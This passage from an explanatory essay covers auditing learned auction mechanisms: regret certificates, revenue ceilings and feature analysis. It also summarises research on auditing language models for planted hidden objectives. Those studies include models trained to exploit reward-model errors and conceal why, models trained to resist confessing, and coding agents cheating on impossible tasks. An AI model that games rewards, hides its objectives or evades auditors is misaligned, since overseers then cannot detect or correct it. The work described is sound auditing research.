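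Two parts of RegretNet don't fit this scheme. One is the softmax that divides up each item, because it uses exponentials. Curry and colleagues replaced it with a sparsemax, which turns a list of scores into the nearest list of shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 become shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

The payment rule multiplies a fraction by the reported value of what the bidder receives. Both numbers depend on the bid, and ordinary solvers can't handle such products. Curry and colleagues tried a slower type of solver that can. They also trained a network that outputs payments directly, penalizing it during training for charging bidders more than their reported value. The network still overcharged honest bidders in about 5% of cases, though never by more than 0.0083.

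In the table below, "fast" means that training also discouraged switches from changing state, so the solver has fewer yes-or-no variables. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two-bidder rows show regret and solving time for the first bidder.

| Bidders and items | Network | Revenue | Regret found by search | Certified regret | Seconds per certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
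| 1 and 2 | Original payment rule | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
| 1 and 2 | Original payment rule, fast | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 and 2 | Direct payments, fast | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 2 | Original payment rule | 0.876 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| 2 and 2 | Original payment rule, fast | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 and 2 | Direct payments, fast | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

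Even with 1,000 steps, the searches found only about 53% to 84% of the certified regret. (The comparison is approximate, because the two columns use different random samples.)

The cost in revenue is harder to judge. Training for fast certificates lowered one-bidder revenue from 0.593 to 0.569, but both figures are higher than any truthful auction can earn, so some of the lost revenue depended on bidders not lying. With two bidders, the loss was negligible. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had lower revenue and higher regret than the original RegretNet, and were unsure whether the new architecture or the tuning was responsible.

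Each certificate covers one bidder with one set of values and rival bids, so the auditor still has to sample cases. If none of 1,000 random cases has regret above 0.1, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all cases do. Sampling matters because regret varies across cases. In the two-bidder networks, it averaged about 0.01 but reached about 0.1 in a few cases.

The largest auctions that Curry and colleagues certified had three bidders and three items, and each certificate took 72 seconds. Extra items slow the solver down much more than extra bidders, because it considers one bidder's lies at a time and each item adds another bid that the bidder can lie about. The ten-item auctions, where RegretFormer's true regret was much higher than reported, are well beyond this range.

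### Proofs that cover every bid

For a single item, later work no longer needs samples. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, use a solver to check Myerson's condition that a winner who raises its bid must still win. For each bidder $i$ and each other outcome $j$ (a rival wins, or nobody does), the solver tries to

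$$\text{maximize } b_i' - b_i \quad \text{such that } i \text{ wins at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ wins at } (b_i', b_{-i}).$$

All the bids are variables, so the search covers every possible auction. If the solver never finds a gap above zero, the allocation is monotone everywhere. Charging each winner its critical value then makes the auction exactly truthful. An auction with five bidders requires 25 of these programs.

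The networks have to be tiny, with two layers of 20 units each. If a network fails the check, Guo and colleagues train a new one or keep training the old one on the violations the solver found. As a last resort, they correct the auction while it runs. The solver finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose, and the winner must bid more than that and pay at least that much.

The table compares average revenue with an upper limit that truthful auctions generally can't reach. Bidders' values are correlated, which makes the best auction much harder to find than in Myerson's case, where values are independent.

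| Bidders | Guo and colleagues' networks | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.26% below | 2.7% below | 4.2% below |
| 3 | 0.36% below | 3.6% below | 3.9% below |
| 5 | 0.87% below | 2.8% below | 2.4% below |

The verified RegretNet is a larger network, with 50 units per layer, and each five-bidder version took 21 to 100 minutes to verify. After all that, it earned less than a second-price auction with a reserve, which anyone can verify by reading the rule. (Guo and colleagues did little tuning of it.)

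Guo and colleagues train their networks to maximize revenue, then raise each bidder's price to the most profitable level at or above that bidder's critical value. An operator could therefore have a mathematical proof of zero regret for an auction designed to take as much as possible from bidders.

Guo and colleagues also suggest auditing other mechanisms by training a small network to imitate them and then verifying the network. This would be a risky way to clear an operator, because the network could pass even if the auction it imitates is rigged. In their own experiments, the imitated rule was rarely monotone, but the networks passed the check because they were too small to reproduce the violations.

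*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates a certified ceiling on the revenue of any truthful auction of several items. The method assigns a penalty to each lie a bidder could tell. Any set of penalties that meets a certain balance condition gives a valid ceiling, and a neural network searches for the set that gives the lowest one. If the training goes badly, the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid.

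With one bidder, two items and uniformly distributed values, a truthful auction can earn at most 0.552. Curry and colleagues' first network earned 0.593, so an auditor could have known from its revenue alone that it wasn't truthful. Revenue below the maximum doesn't show that an auction is truthful, since an untruthful auction can also earn less than 0.552.

The ceiling can also help reveal the objective. With two bidders and two items, it is about 0.89, within 1.8% of what GemNet earns. The welfare-maximizing VCG auction earns 0.667, about 25% less than the ceiling. If an operator claimed to run such a market for efficiency but its revenue was close to the ceiling, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the claim. But the auditor must know how bidders' values are distributed, and the tight ceilings so far assume evenly spread values that are independent across bidders.

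### Looking for features inside the network

These methods establish facts about what the rules do, but not how the network calculates them. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* tries to explain the calculation for CITransNet. Its main example is an auction with two bidders and five items.

At the layer the researchers examined, the network describes each bidder-item pair with 64 numbers, each of which mixes many kinds of information. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts these numbers into 512 features and uses the features to reconstruct the original 64. At most 32 features can be active for any pair, which makes each feature more likely to represent something specific. The reconstruction is accurate enough that using it in place of the original numbers changed payments by only 0.0005 per auction.

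To find out what each feature meant, a language model then examined auctions in which the feature was active or inactive. It wrote a description of at most 35 words and chose the outcome to which the feature seemed most closely related, such as revenue or the share of their value that bidders pay. It wrote that one feature "tends to activate in revenue-rich auctions".

As a test of the descriptions, the language model used them to predict whether each feature would be active in new auctions. 63.0% of the cases it called active were active (the precision), and it found 67.2% of all active cases (the recall). When the descriptions were shuffled among the features, precision fell to 50.5% and recall to 46.0%, about the same as guessing. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but an auditor who relied on a single one would often be wrong.

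Finally, the researchers multiplied each feature by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and reran the auctions. For 165 of the 512 features, the assigned outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction. Among the features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the largest effect on revenue, positive or negative, was only 0.016 standard deviations per unit of strength.

Strengthening a feature significantly raised measured regret for 26 features and lowered it for 17. Some of the 26 with the largest effects leave bidders more surplus. Doubling one of these added 0.033 to average regret. An auditor who searched for harmful features by their effect on regret could easily flag ones that help bidders.

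The researchers also examined a separate network for a single item, where Myerson's theory gives the right answer. One feature was usually weak when the item would go unsold in Myerson's auction and strong when it would sell. The feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9636, so if you pick one auction from each group at random, the feature is weaker in the no-sale auction about 96% of the time. The network had learned something like a reserve price without being given the formula.

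The study doesn't show how much this would help an auditor look for a hidden revenue objective, because no one hid one in its networks. The networks were small, and their designers openly trained them for revenue. A network trained for welfare would also have to calculate payments and would probably have features related to them, so payment features are not evidence of intent to raise revenue. A no-sale feature isn't evidence of it either, since a seller with its own use for the item should also refuse low bids. It would be more informative to train one network for revenue and another for welfare, then ask auditors to tell them apart by their features.

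### When the designer is a language model

If a language model writes the auction rules as code, an auditor may be able to read the rules without knowing why the model chose them. The model itself could have a hidden objective, perhaps one that its training instilled by accident. Researchers have tested whether auditors can find such objectives, though not yet in models that design auctions.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test at Anthropic. One team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team trained Claude to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why. Claude also exploited the other five, which suggests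 it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain one of its odd behaviors and list the others with the same cause. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the one that could not failed.

Each breakthrough came from finding the small set of documents about the 52 errors. The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", used a sparse autoencoder to see which features activated, and looked up the training texts that activated them most. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked just as well.

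The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from the behavior. Searching the data for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it turned up only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote that recipe concerned reward-model errors. The researchers turned these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

This was one experiment with four teams, and the training data described the objective in plain English. Marks and colleagues warn that auditors can't expect such descriptions in practice. If a company trained a model on auction logs and rewarded it for revenue, auditors might find no incriminating document.

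### Follow-up tests without the training data

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They planted 14 hidden behaviors in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including subtle self-promotion and a secret preference for one country's interests. They taught each behavior in two ways, through documents about it and through example conversations, and used two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations produced 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not see the training data and could make ten guesses per audit.

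| Access | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues, no training data | 0 of 1 teams |
| Marks and colleagues, with training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% of audits |
| Chat plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% of audits |
| Chat plus the worst white-box tool | 22.3% of audits |

The best black-box tool used a second language model to write many different openings, which the hidden-behavior model continued as plain text. The worst white-box tool altered the hidden-behavior model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often produced false confessions of misconduct, which misled the auditor.

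White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points, and no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

Some of this is due to the auditor. When the hidden behavior was cheating on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent didn't draw the right conclusion from them. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

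In an experiment closer to a commercial motive, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in two language models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The method builds a dictionary of features from other models that lack the objective, uses it to reconstruct the suspect model's internal activity, and examines the activity it can't reconstruct. Suppressing the features found there stopped the planted behavior completely. But the researchers already knew which prompts would bring out each objective, and an auditor would have to find those prompts first.

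The score from a black-box audit by an AI agent depends heavily on what the agent has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditing agent an unrelated software project to use for inspiration lowered the average score for one pair of auditor and audited model from 4.8 to 1.3. For another pair, giving the auditor transcripts of the audited model's earlier behavior raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of a related research paper, without any transcripts, produced most of that increase. An operator that chose the auditor's background material could therefore influence the result without changing the model.

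### What each kind of inside evidence can establish

An auditor of a learned auction may have to choose which internal records to request first, and each has a different gap.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Who wins and what they pay for any set of bids | Which objective led to those rules |
| Training data | What demand the designer expected | The objective, unless a text or label states it |
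| Loss function | What training rewarded | Changes made after training, and how much bidders lose |
| Launch criteria | Why the operator chose one version over another | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

An auditor can learn much more from the weights when the training data is also available. In the earlier example of a one-bidder menu with a price of 1/3, the training data would show which range of values the designer used, but not what the item is worth to the seller.

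The loss function is the most direct evidence, but a revenue objective isn't always obvious in the code. Guo and colleagues train their auctions for revenue with a loss that contains no payments at all:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_i(b)\, s_i(b).$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the item that bidder $i$ receives, and $m_i$ is a number calculated from the bids and the distribution of values. For one bidder with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, $m = \max(2b - 1,\, 0)$. This is Myerson's formula with negative results replaced by 0, but an auditor who searched the code for "payment" or "revenue" might find nothing.

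A clear loss function can also mislead auditors about what an auction does. In the airport auction, a small weight on revenue eliminated most of the airlines' surplus.

Launch criteria matter because an operator can pursue revenue without putting it in the loss. Suppose it trains 20 networks purely for welfare, with different random starting points, and deploys the one that earns the most. If revenue varies between networks with a standard deviation of 2%, the chosen network will earn about 3.7% more than average. The training code would still contain only the stated welfare objective. Some selection of this kind is normal practice. Guo and colleagues, for example, retrain from scratch when a network earns too little.

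Most companies check how a change affects revenue, so a revenue figure in a launch report proves little. Decisions where revenue and the stated objective conflict are more informative. Suppose an operator that promises efficiency tests two changes. One raises revenue by 2% and lowers welfare by 1%, and the other lowers revenue by 1% and raises welfare by 2%. If the operator repeatedly launches changes like the first and rejects changes like the second, the auditor has better evidence of its real objective than the weights could provide. The auditor therefore needs records of rejected changes as well as launched ones. Google's launch documents were valuable in court because they recorded what the company measured when it made its decisions.

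I would therefore ask

 for the launch records and the loss function first when the question is intent, and for the weights and live logs when the question is how much bidders lost.

### The operator's case for secrecy

Operators have good reasons to keep this material private. Competitors could copy the weights at almost no cost. The training data may contain advertisers' past bids, which their rivals would want to see. And a bidder with the weights could run the same solver as Curry and colleagues, which outputs the most profitable false bid as well as the regret.

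Large bidders would benefit most from such a leak. Curry and colleagues mention a similar problem in Boston, where some parents learned to game the old school assignment system and others didn't, until the city replaced it with a truthful one.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with a claim that the auction is truthful. If honest bidding is every bidder's best choice, knowing the rules doesn't help anyone bid better. An operator that says disclosure would let bidders game the auction is admitting that something can be gamed, whether in the auction itself or in a connected system such as the click predictions.

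All three reasons are also much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. The court ruling that refused to make Google publish its auction logic was about publication. An independent auditor could examine the weights and launch records on the operator's premises and publish only the conclusions.

Auditors need to keep some details of their tests secret from the operator. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models harder to audit by collecting the prompts that drew out confessions and training the models against them. An operator that knew which misreports an auditor would try could train its auction against them in the same way. To prevent this, the auditor can have the operator make a cryptographic commitment to its weights before the auditor chooses the tests.
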